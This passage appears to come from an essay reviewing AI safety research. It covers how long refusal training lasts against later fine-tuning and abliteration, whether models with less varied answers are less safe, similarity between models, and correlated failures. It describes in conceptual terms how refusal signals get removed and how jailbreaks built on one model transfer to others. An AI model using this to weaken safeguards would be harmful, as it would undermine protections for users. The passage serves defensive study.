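The models that had learned specific explanations were the safest at both the start and the end. Zhang and colleagues conclude that varied, specific refusals last longer, but much of the final advantage was there from the start. The log-odds of a harmful answer rose by about the same amount with specific explanations as with stock refusals in Mistral (3.0 in both cases) and by slightly more in Qwen (1.3 against 1.1). The rise was clearly smaller only in Llama (1.0 against 1.7). In Mistral and Qwen, then, the explanations seem to have made the models safer at the start without slowing the later loss of refusals.

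The Llama advantage also shrinks under a stricter measure. When the researchers counted only answers with usable harmful details, the rates after the initial safety training were 20.8 percent with specific explanations and 23.5 percent with stock refusals.

Another experiment suggests why stock refusals are weak. Models learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, within roughly 100 training steps. A model can evidently learn to produce the words "I can't help with that" without learning much about what makes a request harmful. A stock refusal is both narrow and shallow. Replacing it with specific explanations changes both properties, and either change could explain an improvement. The explanations were also longer, so length is another possible factor. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) proposes a related mechanism,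 in which short, formulaic refusals concentrate the safety signal in one place inside the model, while fuller ones spread it out and make it harder to remove.

Not every attempt to deepen refusal worked. To teach recovery, Zhang and colleagues also trained models on examples that begin with unsafe text and then turn to a safe reply. When the safe replies were stock refusals, Llama's rate of harmful answers, measured before further training, rose from 42 to 77 percent, apparently because the model also learned from the unsafe text. Mistral's rate fell from 24 to 16 percent.

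*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2025) measured variety and safety together in systems that write several candidate answers and then pick one. Inputs that made the candidates less varied led to more unsafe picks. This is to be expected, because similar candidates are more likely to all be unsafe at once. If each of eight candidates has a 50 percent chance of being unsafe, a perfect selector will find a safe one 99.6 percent of the time when the candidates are independent, but only 50 percent of the time when they are identical. However, the inputs also pushed the models towards complying, so we can't tell from this study how much of the increase in unsafe picks came from the loss of variety.

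Greater variety need not reduce safety either. A different group, also Zhang and colleagues, asked models for several answers with probabilities, and they report that this made answers more varied without making them less safe.

A cleaner test would be to train several versions of one base model to refuse equally often but differ in how varied their answers are, then try attacks that were not used in training any of them. The Olmo 3 models would be a convenient starting point because Karouzos and colleagues have already measured the variety of these models' answers at each stage.

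### When different models give the same answer

Narrowing might also make many systems fragile in the same ways. Every copy of a chatbot has the same weights, so an attack that works on one copy will usually work on the others. If different companies' models are also alike, switching to another company's model offers less protection than it seems to.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions and analysed 25 of the models in detail. The average similarity in meaning between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is an exact match. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models. The researchers leave the cause open and list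 shared pre-training data, alignment and contamination among the possibilities.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers need a better comparison. The original study compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, which is only about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of the range for different models.

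Some of the effect remains after this comparison. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, and the original study's pairs scored that high two to three times as often. A river also appeared in 90.2 percent of the original metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues could check. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a human baseline. The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. It would be 1 if the models' answers never overlapped and about 22 if they were completely mixed.

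Models can also look alike in one setting and different in another. Ko and Geiping found that when models debated themselves at length, different models' debates ended in separate regions. The evidence for a hivemind is therefore moderate for short creative answers and weak for behaviour in general.

### Whether models fail together

Similar metaphors are not a safety problem in themselves. What matters for safety is whether models fail on the same inputs. Suppose a company uses one model to check another, and each fails on a share *p* of cases. If *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, both fail on

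*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

of cases. With *p* at 5 percent, that is 0.25 percent if the failures are independent and 2.6 percent if the correlation is 0.5. The correlated checker misses about ten times as many of the failures that it is there to catch.

Models' mistakes seem to be correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did so more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection. Some agreement is expected by chance, since two models that pick wrong answers at random on a four-choice question will agree a third of the time. Errors in the answer key would also cause accurate models to be marked wrong for giving the same correct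 answer, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that attacks developed entirely on one model can work on another, which saves attackers computing time and means they don't need direct access to the target. The inputs in the study by Nahin and colleagues also worked on models from other companies. One reason may be that many models have similar internal mechanisms for refusing, since quite different jailbreaks tend to weaken the same feature.

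The overlap is far from complete, though. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal behaviour was stable within a family of models, even across sizes and generations, but differed between developers. They attribute the differences to post-training rather than architecture. On this evidence, post-training increases similarity among one developer's models more than it does across developers, so a customer who wants protection from shared failures should probably combine models from different developers.

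Shared faults also have an advantage, since people can find them once and fix them everywhere. Redundant refusal training, for example, helped in all five models tested, which would each have needed a different remedy if they had failed for different reasons.

Suppose 100 systems each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one, but almost no chance of more than a few. If the failures can only come from one shared fault, there is a 99 percent chance that no system fails and a 1 percent chance that all 100 do. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. The shared fault is worse if 100 simultaneous failures do more than 100 times the damage of one. Newman and colleagues' cautious forester gives up some yield to avoid this kind of loss.

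How far a single fix can offset this depends on who finds the fault first and how quickly the fix spreads. A company can update a chatbot on its own servers in a day, but it can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded.
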